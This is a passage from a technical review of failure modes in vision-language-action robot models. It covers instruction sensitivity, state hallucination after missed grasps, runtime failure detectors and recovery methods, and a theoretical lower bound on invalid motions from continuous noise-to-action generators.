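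A second disagreement is about what selects the movement. Grant and colleagues conclude that the scene selects it and that language matters only when the scene allows more than one task. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% in the Goal suite and from 91.0% to 31.6% in the Object suite. When told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. But the scene should identify the task in the Object suite, so a drop of almost 60 points there suggests that language matters more than they conclude. Chen and colleagues give language a larger role. When they changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, the words selected the wrong movement in 21 of 30 rollouts, and the arm carried out a different demonstrated task.

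Jiang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In the Object suite, π0.5 reached for the new target in 13.0% of rollouts and for the old one in 86.5%. On real robots the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%. Two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, reached for the old target in more than 96% of simulated rollouts, so learning to predict video did not prevent the problem. These results favour lookup by scene over lookup by instruction only if the two objects stood in different spots in their own demonstrations. Otherwise, a lookup by instruction would retrieve the movement for the newly named object and produce the same reach.

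Jiang and colleagues add that the new target is "encoded" in the model, because a linear classifier could identify the target almost perfectly from the model's internal vectors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the classifier read the vectors of the instruction tokens, which bring the object's name into the model, but it does show that fine-tuning had not erased the name. They also estimated how much each input contributes to the action through attention. Instruction tokens supplied about a quarter of the total for π0.5 on LIBERO and a tenth on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause.

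More varied training data did not solve the problem when Emukpere and colleagues trained SmolVLA to grasp one of five objects by name. It succeeded in 90% of rollouts when each object stayed within a region of 4 by 6 centimetres, but in only 2% when objects could stand anywhere on the table, even with 100,000 demonstrations. π0.5 reached 6%. With fully random placement, SmolVLA grasped any object at all in only 12% of rollouts, down from 98%, although the paper's title describes the models' skills as robust. A second test more clearly separates the ability to grasp from the ability to choose the right object. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of rollouts in those regions. In the other two, it never grasped the right object but still grasped something in 31% of rollouts.

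### One word in the instruction

In the corrected table, rewording lowers π0.5's success rate by at most two points. But *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in 100% of rollouts when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". In one comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 points.

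The authors searched for these extreme cases. They compared 426 pairs of wordings without correcting for the number of comparisons, and estimate that about 21 would pass their significance test by chance. They discarded eight of 23 significant sets because the less successful phrase could have meant another object in the scene. But a gap of 98 points over 50 rollouts per phrase is far larger than chance would explain. Large gaps were also much more common on tasks from the model's fine-tuning data (44% of pairs) than on other tasks (5%).

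So the same model can ignore an instruction's meaning and depend on its exact words, as one would expect if the words retrieve stored movements. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation well. On the task with the bowl next to the ramekin, 12.8% of rollouts succeeded when one of five synonyms replaced "ramekin", compared with 70.9% when one of three made-up words did. A synonym may resemble some other training instruction while a made-up word resembles none, but that is a guess. On another task, both kinds of replacement worked more than 90% of the time.

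World-action models are sensitive to wording too. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), three of these models reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often with one description of an arrangement than with an equivalent one. For a task with a mustard bottle and a box, 20 of 24 runs succeeded with one wording and two with the other.

### Training on other scenes

Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted the scene, replayed the transformed movement and kept the attempts that succeeded. They trained on each original demonstration together with its counterpart. Average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% with new targets or goals.

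On a real UR5e arm, they compared training on 400 demonstrations in one layout with training on 400 spread over four. Success at positions absent from training rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. In the familiar layout it fell from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40, a drop that could be chance. Emukpere and colleagues saw little benefit from 250 times as many demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations cannot explain the difference between the two studies' results. Their fully random scenes may be a harder problem than four layouts.

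The extra demonstrations all end in success, so they give a model more practice at finding an object but none at stopping when the object is missing.

### Training on instructions to refuse

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, built a dataset for this purpose, called RAMA. It has 14,412 instructions that a robot should refuse, 159 of them reserved for testing. They cover six kinds of defect:

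- a colour or texture that nothing in the scene has;
- a shape or size that nothing in the scene has;
- an object that is absent, as in the salad-dressing case;
- a movement the arm cannot make;
- a danger to people, the surroundings or the robot;
- a request that is nonsense or has nothing to do with the scene.

About half the training instructions combine several defects. The team made many of them by editing real instructions. For example, "go push the blue block" became a request for an orange block that did not exist.

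RationalVLA has two parts, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and a separate movement policy. The vision-language model reads the instruction and the image and produces one of two special tokens. The "act" token carries a vector that guides the movement policy. The "reject" token becomes a vector of zeros, which stops the arm.

Song and colleagues tested RationalVLA on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. Each rollout began with a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed all five tasks in 20.7% of rollouts. The best alternative, which used GPT-4o to screen instructions for the same kind of movement policy, did so in 6.2%. They also ran two-part trials on a real arm, in which the first instruction involved an absent or unreachable object. RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of these trials and the GPT-4o combination in 8.3%.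 Some of this advantage comes from handling unfamiliar wording better, not from refusing defective instructions. Spa-Bench, by Tien-Smith and colleagues, also included tests on a real arm of instructions with no valid target.

A robot trained to refuse some requests may also refuse valid ones. Song and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but their other results give an upper limit. With only valid, familiar instructions, RationalVLA completed the first task in 95.7% of rollouts, against 93.8% for the movement policy alone. Since a refused task counts as a failure, RationalVLA wrongly refused at most 4.3% of first tasks. With unfamiliar wording, it completed 80.9% of first tasks, so it wrongly refused at most 19.1%.

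### Rewriting the instruction

Watts and Cui reword the user's request and leave the robot model unchanged. A language model writes 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish", based on which phrasings worked in simulation. Another model rewrites the request by these rules before each rollout. This raised π0's success rate from 23% to about 28% on requests that people had written for unfamiliar tasks. π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on the LIBERO suites it was trained on, but did not change on other LIBERO tasks.

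Rewriting an instruction delays the start by roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model used, and can make a good instruction worse. When a language model rewrote the standard instructions without the special rules, π0's success fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, though this is weak evidence because there were only 12 instructions. CoVer, a method that generates several phrasings and movements at every step and selects the best-scoring pair, lowered it to 26.4%. Neither method deals with a missing bottle, because rephrasing a request for the salad dressing doesn't change which object the robot is asked to get.

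### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to strengthen the influence of the instruction while the robot runs. The model predicts a movement twice, with the instruction and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. For a flow-matching model this can take the form

*v* = *v*(*o*, no instruction) + *w* · [*v*(*o*, *ℓ*) − *v*(*o*, no instruction)]

Setting *w* = 1 produces the ordinary prediction, and a larger *w* gives the instruction more weight. Counterfactual Action Guidance, a 2026 method that Chen and colleagues contrast with their own, also strengthens the instruction's influence at run time without new demonstrations.

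The method depends on the instruction already moving the arm in the right direction. In Grant and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of Object rollouts with an empty instruction, so the instruction probably makes little difference for the method to amplify. Where an instruction triggers the wrong familiar movement, a larger *w* could reinforce the error. If the named object is missing, giving its name more weight does nothing to make the arm stop.

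The method also has drawbacks when the instruction is valid. With the timings given earlier for π0, running the backbone and the expert a second time adds 59 milliseconds to a 73-millisecond cycle, unless the computer can do both runs at once. The exaggeration can also distort a correct movement. Suppose the correct elbow angle is 0.50 radians, and the model predicts exactly that with the instruction and 0.40 without it. Applied directly to these angles, *w* = 2 gives 0.60, which puts a gripper 60 centimetres from the elbow about 6 centimetres off target.

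## State hallucination: carrying on after a missed grasp

In the removal test above, the arm reached for a bottle that was no longer in the scene. More often, the object is there but the gripper misses it. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) list near-miss grasps among the recurring failures of four models they ran on a two-armed robot. A miss does little harm if the arm tries again, but it causes problems if the arm carries on as if the grasp had worked.

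### How often it happens

The definition of state hallucination used here comes from an October 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who measured it on simulated pick-and-place tasks. They tested OpenVLA on three LIBERO tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 on six tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The published percentages are consistent with 50 rollouts for OpenVLA and 105 for π0.5.

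The simulator tracks the true positions of the gripper and object, so the labels are reliable. On a real robot, the labels depend on what is visible. A "clean success" is a successful rollout with no grasp, transport or place hallucination, and a "hallucination failure" is a failed rollout with at least one. In a few rollouts, the gripper closed on air but the task still succeeded.

The table gives the share of rollouts in per cent, before and after the remedy described below.

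| | OpenVLA, before | after | π0.5, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 26.0 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 54.3 |
| Clean success | 16.0 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 52.4 |
| Hallucination failure | 60.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 21.0 |
| Grasp hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 22.9 |
| Transport hallucination | 38.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Place hallucination | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Before the remedy, 81% of OpenVLA's failures and 64% of π0.5's contained at least one hallucination. These shares probably overstate the problem, especially for π0.5, because a near miss counts as a hallucination and a slip does not, although both may come from the same small aiming error. Carrying on after a miss is better evidence that the model has lost track of the object. OpenVLA did so in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in fewer than 8%.

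### Attention and sparse features

Lee and colleagues first looked at which parts of the image the action tokens attended to just before events such as a grasp. In successful rollouts, attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target. In hallucination failures, less of it went to them and more went to the background. This evidence is only suggestive, because they show representative rollouts and give no average.

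They then looked for patterns in the model's internal vectors. A single number in such a vector rarely has a clear meaning, because the network mixes many patterns across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network meant to separate them. It converts each image token's vector into 4,096 new numbers, called features, sets all but the 100 largest to zero, and reconstructs the original vector from those 100. Training under this restriction tends to produce features that each respond to one recurring pattern.

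The next step is to find features that go with hallucination. For each feature, the program averages its strength over one region of the image, such as the gripper, and takes the highest value during the rollout. It then averages these peaks over all hallucination failures (*H*), all clean successes (*C*) and all other failures (*N*). The score that Lee and colleagues use simplifies to

2.5 *H* − 1.5 *C* − *N*

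A feature that is equally strong in all three groups scores 0. One with averages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 1.55. The five region-feature pairs with the highest scores become targets to suppress, and five others that are strongest in clean successes become targets to strengthen.

### What unlearning does to the policy

"Unlearning" here means further training, with no demonstrations deleted. Lee and colleagues freeze the autoencoder and the model's original weights, and train only small added matrices (LoRA adapters). If *z* is the strength of a feature, training minimises

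average of *z*² over the features to suppress − λ · average of *z* over the features to strengthen

with the first average taken on hallucination failures and the second on clean successes. Nothing in this formula tells the arm what to do after a miss. The robot no longer needs the autoencoder once training ends, so the method adds no separate monitoring step at run time.

OpenVLA's success rate more than doubled, and π0.5's rose by 12 percentage points. In 50 rollouts on a real Franka arm, across both models, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points and hallucination failures fell by 22. However, the method also made about 11% of previously correct behaviour incorrect, on average. A cruder form of unlearning, which trains the model away from the actions in failed rollouts, reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 4.8%.

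### Cause or association

The attention maps and feature scores show only association. A feature that is strong when the gripper closes on air may just respond to what an empty gripper looks like. The unlearning experiment is stronger evidence because changing the features also changed the behaviour. The choice of features also mattered. The full method reduced the average hallucination rate from 55.0% to 33.5%, while selecting features without considering image regions reduced it only to 45.8%.

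Training that alters a few features also alters everything that depends on the same weights. OpenVLA's failures without hallucination fell from 14% to 4% of rollouts, which suggests that the method did more than remove hallucination, though the counts are small (about seven rollouts and two). A control that suppressed five random features would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training. A more direct test would be to amplify the suspect features during a successful rollout and see whether the gripper starts to close early. Lee and colleagues report neither test, so although the features plausibly contribute to the failures, how specific their effect is remains unknown.

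### False completion: too much weight on joint readings?

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study an overlapping failure they call false completion, in which the policy has stopped making significant movements, as if finished, while the images show that the goal is unmet. They propose a more specific cause, which is that the policy relies too much on the joint readings and too little on the cameras.

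They tested this with π0 on a real robot that had to pick up and place a cup. In each trial they made the gripper close too early, near the cup but without holding it. The arm went on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials. When they replaced the joint readings with zeros, it did so in only 17 of 50 and returned to the cup in the other 33. This is good evidence that the readings help to cause the behaviour. But without the readings, the success rate in normal operation fell from 70% to 40%.

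The balance between joint readings and images may not fully explain why a model carries on after a missed grasp. The original OpenVLA receives no joint readings, yet it carried on after a missed grasp in 38% of Lee and colleagues' rollouts. The gripper's own reading can also reveal the miss. If the gripper held a cup every time it closed in the demonstrations, training gives the model little reason to distinguish closing on a cup from closing on nothing, in either the readings or the images. The lack of failed grasps in the training data would then matter more than the balance between the two inputs.

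The ReViP model keeps the joint readings and adds a second vision-language model to describe the current stage of the task, for example that the cream cheese is not in the gripper. A small network turns that description into numbers that rescale and shift the image and instruction tokens before the action expert uses them. On eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or relocated objects, Li and colleagues report a 26% gain over π0.

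### Alarms from the model's own signals

Another approach is to leave the policy unchanged and try to detect failures while the robot runs. A detector's recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms set off by real failures.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals that the policy already produces. One is disagreement between successive action chunks. Suppose the last chunk planned gripper positions of 10, 11 and 12 centimetres for the next three steps, and the new chunk plans 10, 9 and 8. The average difference is 2 centimetres. The program divides this by the range of positions in the new chunk, also 2 centimetres, to get a score of 1. It does this because the same disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement. It then smooths the score over time so that a single change of plan does not trigger an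 alarm.

The second signal measures how unfamiliar the action expert's final internal vector *f* is. From the fine-tuning data, the program computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which records how the numbers in the vector vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

For example, if a single number has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 is four standard deviations from the mean and scores 16. The vector also depends on the random noise from which flow matching starts, so the program always uses the same noise for this measurement.

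An alarm sounds when either score passes a threshold set on 20 successful rollouts. For π0.5 on a real arm, the results in per cent were:

| Task | Recall, chunks disagree | Recall, unfamiliar vector | Recall, either | Precision, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 82 | 3 | 82 | 90 |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 50 | 61 | 69 | 52 |
| Toy kitchen, several steps | 89 | 1 | 89 | 95 |
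| Stack two T-shaped pieces | 35 | 53 | 66 | 100 |
| Put a cup in a toy mixer | 17 | 24 | 33 | 100 |

Together, the two signals add about 1 millisecond to a 77-millisecond cycle. Recall is uneven partly because the calibration set is small, so one unusual success can push a threshold too high.

Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss failures in which both the plan and the internal vectors look normal, and that it should not be the only protection near people. An arm that moves smoothly to the shelf with an empty gripper could be such a failure. The disagreement score is less suited to catching it, because that score works best when the arm moves jerkily. The unfamiliarity score is more likely to catch it, because it tended to do better when the policy fell back on default movements that did not fit the scene. The published recall figures do not separate missed grasps from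 other failures.

### A second model that watches

A vision-language model can instead judge from images whether a step has worked. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to do this, using recordings of successful robot tasks and failures derived from them. They created some failures by disturbing a movement in simulation and others by pairing a real recording with the wrong instruction. Guardian compares images from before and after each step, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict on whether the step worked.

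Across four test sets, the failure detector caught 76% of failed steps and raised a false alarm on 9% of successful ones. It caught 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of failures in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. In one example, it made the very error it is meant to catch, judging that the robot had grasped a plate when it had not. In a study of 300 verdicts, most errors began with a wrong description of the images, and few came from faulty reasoning about a correct description.

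Guardian checks a step after it ends, whereas the system in *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) checks every ten control steps and outputs a corrective movement if it detects a problem. In simulation it raised OpenVLA's average success on three cube tasks from 14.7% to 37.3%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 90.7% to 98.7%, while adding 4 to 9 seconds to a run. It distinguished failures from successes with 90.9% accuracy, against 70.1% for GPT-4o. However, 76% of the test cases were failures, since a model that always answered "no failure" scored 24%. A detector that always reported a failure would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4o. The paper doesn't report precision or recall.

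### What a missed alarm and a false alarm cost

Precision depends on how often the robot fails, and failure rates in benchmarks rarely match those in real use. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 steps with Guardian's overall rates. A false alarm adds 10 seconds for a needless second attempt. A correct alarm also adds 10 seconds, if the second attempt works. A missed failure takes someone 2 minutes to put right when they find the empty shelf later. Each check takes 4.3 seconds, which is Guardian's time on a data-centre graphics card when it writes out its reasoning.

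| | 10% of steps fail | 2% of steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 76 | 15 |
| Failures missed | 24 | 5 |
| False alarms | 81 | 88 |
| Precision | 48% | 15% |
| Time lost without a monitor | 200 min | 40 min |
| Time lost to errors and alarms with it | 74 min | 27 min |
| Time spent on checks | 72 min | 72 min |

With these figures, one missed failure wastes as much time as twelve false alarms, so a sensitive detector makes sense. The monitor saves 54 minutes with the less reliable robot but loses 59 with the more reliable one, mostly on the checks. Guardian can answer in 0.68 seconds without reasoning, with slightly lower accuracy. This would cut the checks to 11 minutes, and the monitor would then save roughly as much time as it uses on the more reliable robot.

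The consequences of an error depend on the setting. An arm that wrongly concludes its gripper is empty may open it to try again and drop a full cup. In a handover, a missed alarm can put a person at risk, so the harm can't be measured in minutes lost.

Pacaud and colleagues found something similar in real-robot trials of a system in which a language model plans the steps and a separate policy moves the arm. Without a monitor, the system succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary trials and in 9 of 60 trials where a person moved or swapped objects. With a general vision-language model as the monitor, untrained on robot failures, successes rose to 25 in the disturbed trials but fell to 28 in the ordinary ones. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's poor judgement of success and failure, though it is small enough to be chance. With Guardian as the monitor, successes rose to 44 in the ordinary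 trials and 38 in the disturbed ones.

### Recovering after the alarm

For a missed grasp, a geometric check may be better than a general model's judgement. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, run one when the gripper closes. Software finds the gripper and the object in the camera images, estimates their distance and builds a three-dimensional set of points for each. It calls for a new grasp if any of three conditions holds:

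- the object's centre is too far from the centre of the grasp;
- the surfaces at the two contact points do not face in opposing directions;
- the jaws have closed to their mechanical limit.

The last condition uses the gripper reading that π0 failed to act on in the cup experiment. In tests on five tasks, this monitor made the right decision 93.8% of the time and took 0.24 seconds, compared with 71.4% and 3.4 seconds for GPT-4.1 given the same observations.

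After an alarm, the same VLA receives a new instruction, such as to grasp again. It can follow the instruction because Xiao and colleagues also train it on short demonstrations of recovery. They record where about 100 trial runs went wrong, generate new situations with similar errors and demonstrate how to recover from each.

On a pair of real SO-101 arms, π0 succeeded in 30.8% of trials alone, 36.3% with FailSafe and 50.0% with CARE, averaged over four tasks with 100 trials each. The FailSafe figure comes from Xiao and colleagues' own reproduction of that method. In a simulated test on five tasks, the monitor and new instructions alone raised π0's success from 31.6% to 35.8%, the recovery demonstrations alone raised it to 40.8%, and the two together raised it to 54.8%. On three tasks, returning the arm to the end of the previous stage and letting it try again, without any recovery training,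 raised success only from 39.7% to 45.7%, while the full method reached 64.0%.

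## Soh and Lim's theory: why valid options can blend into an invalid motion

Monitors and recovery training deal with failures that have already begun, while Soh and Lim study an earlier stage, when the model generates the movement. They prove that a model able to produce two different good movements in the same situation must sometimes produce a bad one. The proof covers models that turn random noise into movement, including π0.5 and GR00T.

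### A continuous map from noise to movement

Soh and Lim call the function *f*(*s*, *a*) introduced earlier, which is 0 for an invalid action, a physical validity oracle. It has complete knowledge of the scene, which no robot has, so it serves the analysis and is not a check that a robot could run. If the action is a whole chunk, every position along the way has to be valid, not just the last one. With *z* for the noise and π(*s*, *z*) for the resulting movement, the hallucination probability in a state is

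*H*(*s*) = Pr[ *f*(*s*, π(*s*, *z*)) = 0 ]

The proof requires two assumptions about the generator. First, the noise comes from a connected region and has some probability everywhere in it, as normally distributed noise does. Second, in a fixed scene, the movement changes continuously with the noise, so a small enough change in *z* causes only a small change in the movement. Flow matching meets the second condition because each integration step is continuous, which makes the whole chain of steps continuous.

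Soh and Lim also assume a deterministic world that the model observes completely, which is easier than the conditions real robots face. The hallucinations in the proof therefore do not come from poor vision or chance.

### From left to right through the bottle

In the earlier bottle example, a command of −1 went left, +1 went right and 0 hit the bottle. The proof runs as follows:

1. Pick one noise value that sends the arm left and another that sends it right.
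2. Move gradually from the first noise value to the second. The movement also changes gradually, from the left route to the right one.
3. The bottle separates the two routes, so no gradual change leads from one to the other through valid movements alone. Somewhere on the way, the movement is invalid.
4. An arm that runs into the middle of the bottle still hits it if its path shifts by a hair. All noise values close enough to the one in step 3 therefore give an invalid movement too.
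5. Normal noise lands in that neighbourhood with a probability above zero, so *H*(*s*) is above zero.

Neither more data nor a larger network changes this result, as long as the map stays continuous and the model uses both routes.

The argument comes from research on image generators. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) proved that a generator of this kind, trained on several separate classes of pictures, has a region of noise that produces pictures outside all of those classes. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) added that the generator's map from noise to pictures has to become steeper as the probability between the classes shrinks.

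Trained robot models seem to divide up their noise in this way. In *MOSS*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a flow-matching model 1,000 times on a simulated task with four routes to the goal. On average, higher noise values led to higher routes. Centring the noise on the average for the lowest route raised the share of runs that took it from 19% to 62%, and doing the same for the highest route raised its share from 24% to 56%. The noise regions for neighbouring routes overlapped considerably, so the borders in a trained model are blurred.

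### A lower bound on the hallucination rate

A probability above zero could still be one in a billion, so Soh and Lim use distances to put a number on it. They assume that there are *M* separate options, any two of them at least 2*W* apart, and that every movement that misses an option by less than *W* is invalid. The Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the steepest rate at which the movement changes with the noise, so shifting the noise by 0.01 shifts the movement by at most 0.01 *L*.

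Noise values that lead to different options must then be at least 2*W*/*L* apart. Each option's region of noise therefore has a border strip of width *W*/*L* that produces invalid movements, and the strips do not overlap. A theorem about normal distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives the least probability that such a strip can contain. Adding up the strips gives

*H* ≥ Σ [ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pᵢ*) + *W*/*L*) − *pᵢ* ] − *q*

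Here *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *x*. The last term, *q*, is the probability that the noise falls outside the region in which *L* holds. (Strictly, *pᵢ* counts only noise inside that region.)

With two equally likely options and no tail term *q*, each option has probability *p* = (1 − *H*)/2. Substituting this into the formula leaves the condition *p* ≤ Φ(−*W*/*L*), and therefore

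*H* ≥ 1 − 2Φ(−*W*/*L*)

At least 8% of movements are invalid if *W*/*L* is 0.1, and at least 0.8% if it is 0.01. The minimum rises slowly with more options. At *W*/*L* = 0.1, it is 12% for four equally likely options and 16% for ten.

The bottle example shows how strongly the result depends on *L*. Suppose every command between −0.5 and +0.5 hits the bottle, so that *W* = 0.5, and suppose the network has learned the ideal velocities exactly. The rate then depends on the number of integration steps:

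| Integration steps | *L* | Lower bound on *H* | Actual *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 42% |
| 5 | 33 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 4,460 | 0.009% | 0.010% |

The bound is close to the true rate in every row. But with ten steps, the number π0.5 uses, the true rate is only one collision in 10,000 draws. A trained network would probably do worse, because it is unlikely to reproduce such a steep map exactly. The theorem rules out only a rate of zero, so a useful figure for a real robot requires measuring *L* for that model in that scene.

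The tail term can also cancel the bound. In their experiments with two-dimensional noise, Soh and Lim estimated *L* within a distance of 3 from the centre. About 1.1% of the noise falls outside that circle, which is more than the 0.8% in the example above.

Soh and Lim trained a flow-matching model and a diffusion model on points in a plane, all taken from valid parallel strips separated by forbidden gaps. They then drew a million samples for each combination of settings and counted those that fell outside the strips. The hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips, and it also rose with *W*/*L*. The bound grows more slowly with the number of options than the measured rate did, but here each new strip also added a gap. A model can therefore hallucinate even when all its training examples are valid, but these experiments don't show how often a model controlling a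 robot arm would do so.

### Dropping an option, or switching abruptly

A model can avoid the problem by always going left. With *W*/*L* = 0.1, the minimum falls from 8% for an even split between two routes to about 4% for a 90:10 split, and to zero if the model uses only one. But a model that only goes left has no alternative when someone puts a box there. Soh and Lim present this as a dilemma, because a continuous model can avoid hallucination only by losing options, a failure known as mode collapse.

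Soh and Lim's formula also allows a third possibility, a very large *L*. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) independently reach the same conclusion in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. In their analysis, a model that covers many separate options needs either sharp transitions in the noise or "bridge" movements that no one demonstrated.

Sharp transitions can also be a problem, because steep gradients can amplify numerical errors. In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that any map from normal noise to well-separated options must have steep gradients, whatever the network's architecture. In the ten-step bottle example, changing the starting noise by 0.0001 can shift the command by more than 0.4, almost half the distance from the bottle's centre to a clean pass.

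### When the valid movements are connected

The proof fails if the left route can be changed gradually into the right one while the movement stays valid. An arm above a table can often pass over the bottle, which connects the two routes. Soh and Lim illustrate their theorem with a robot that has to drive round a kitchen island, which it cannot pass over.

The routes are also connected through standing still if the arm starts at rest and nothing else in the scene moves. A valid one-second chunk for one route can be gradually slowed until the arm doesn't move, and movement along the other route can then be gradually increased from there. Every chunk in this sequence is valid because the arm covers only part of a path that was free. By the physical definition alone, the bottle therefore does not force a hallucination within a chunk, and the noise in between could make the arm move slowly or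 stay still.

The theorem applies again if the chunk must also get the arm past the bottle. Soh and Lim accept part of this objection. They note that the valid movements for a single small step are often connected, and that the separation returns once only movements that still reach the goal in time count as valid. A trained model may of course blend two routes into a collision even where the theorem does not force it to, but then better training could in principle remove the error. (The paper's separate result on tight tolerances does not need separate options.)

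It is also unclear how often robots face a real choice between routes. Datres and colleagues found few situations in standard simulated benchmarks where the same observation went with several different actions. Plain regression, which cannot represent two options, remained competitive on those benchmarks. Their experiment on a real robot with two ways of doing a task did support the theory. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that generative models succeed on common benchmarks because they compute the action in several steps, with some randomness during training, and not because they can handle several options. In that study, a simple two-step regression model essentially matched flow matching.

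The barrier therefore probably explains few of the failures on benchmarks such as LIBERO. It should matter more in a home or factory where several people demonstrated the same job in different ways. Even there, the model faces the choice only at certain moments in a rollout. Once the first few commands have taken the arm to the left of the bottle, the new images make the model more likely to keep it there.

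### Choosing the option first

The proof relies on a continuous path through the noise, which a discrete choice breaks. For example, a model could first select "left" or "right" and then generate a movement for that choice alone. No noise value lies halfway between the two choices, so nothing forces an in-between movement. The assumption also fails for models that output commands as tokens, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, because a tiny change in the random draw can switch one token for another. These models can still select a bad token, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

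The idea is older than VLAs. *MMGAN* (2019) includes a proof that an image generator that draws its noise from separate regions can approximate separate classes of pictures with small error. In robotics, the Behavior Transformer sorts demonstrated actions into clusters, predicts a cluster and then adds a continuous correction, according to *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026).

Soh and Lim recommend hybrids of this kind. The work they cite includes a planner that generates symbolic and continuous steps together, a method that composes skills hierarchically, and a diffusion policy with separate expert networks for manipulation skills. These examples show that such designs are feasible. They are weaker evidence that the designs reduce hallucination, because the systems differ from ordinary VLAs in many other ways and Soh and Lim tested only flow matching and diffusion.

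Ma and colleagues tested this more directly, although they measured control over the choice rather than invalid movements. They gave each option its own source of noise, centred in a different place, and moved the sources apart only when the options diverge. The user chooses an option by drawing noise from its source. Across three tasks on a real robot, the arm took the requested option in 84% of trials and succeeded in 85%. A flow-matching model that received the choice as an extra input took the requested option in only 41% and succeeded in 73%. On two of the tasks, it never followed one of the two possible requests. This resembles the behaviour of the VLAs that ignored a changed instruction when the scene suggested a familiar movement.

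The method needs a fixed list of options and a label for every demonstration. It also does not fully avoid the problem the theorem describes, because the sources are normal distributions with overlapping tails and one continuous network serves them all. Some noise therefore still leads to movements between the options, though such noise is much rarer when the sources are far apart. *MARS Policy* (2026) instead generates movements from random noise only where several options exist and uses a deterministic method elsewhere.

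### Errors over a long task

Soh and Lim also consider tasks with many steps. They define a progress action as a valid action after which the robot can still reach the goal in the time left. If the chance of a progress action is at most γ at every step, the chance of completing a task of *T* steps is at most

γ^*T*

With a per-step probability of 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds at most 37% of the time. At 0.999, the limit is 90%. A step is one decision by the model, so 100 steps take 50 seconds for a robot that computes a new chunk every half second.

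The result depends heavily on γ. A missed grasp still counts as progress if the robot has time to try again. Suppose a robot has to grasp ten objects and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. With one attempt per object, it completes the job 35% of the time, and with up to two attempts per object, 90% of the time. Correction from new images is therefore consistent with the formula and can bring γ much closer to 1. The robot must notice the miss first, which a model with state hallucination fails to do.

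Longer chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder, because more of the path has to be valid and the arm moves for longer without new images. Soh and Lim expect an intermediate length to work best. However, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports tests in simulation and on real robots that suggest fewer decisions are not the main reason chunks improve performance.

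Earlier theory had shown that small errors in imitation learning can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunks prevent this growth under some conditions, and that exploratory demonstrations prevent it under others.

### Sampling plans and checking them

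A robot with time to spare can generate several complete plans, check each one in a simulator or with a second model, and carry out the first that passes. If none passes, it does nothing. In Soh and Lim's analysis, if the checker accepts an invalid plan with probability ε, the chance of carrying out an invalid plan after *q* proposals is at most *q*ε. Extra proposals make the robot more likely to find a valid plan, but each one is another chance to accept an invalid one.

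Suppose every step of a plan is valid with probability 0.99, and the checker accepts 90% of valid plans and 1% of invalid ones. If the robot keeps sampling until a plan passes, the results are:

| Steps in the plan | Proposals that are valid | Proposals per accepted plan | Accepted plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3 | 98% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 19 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 63 | 37% |
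| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.4% |

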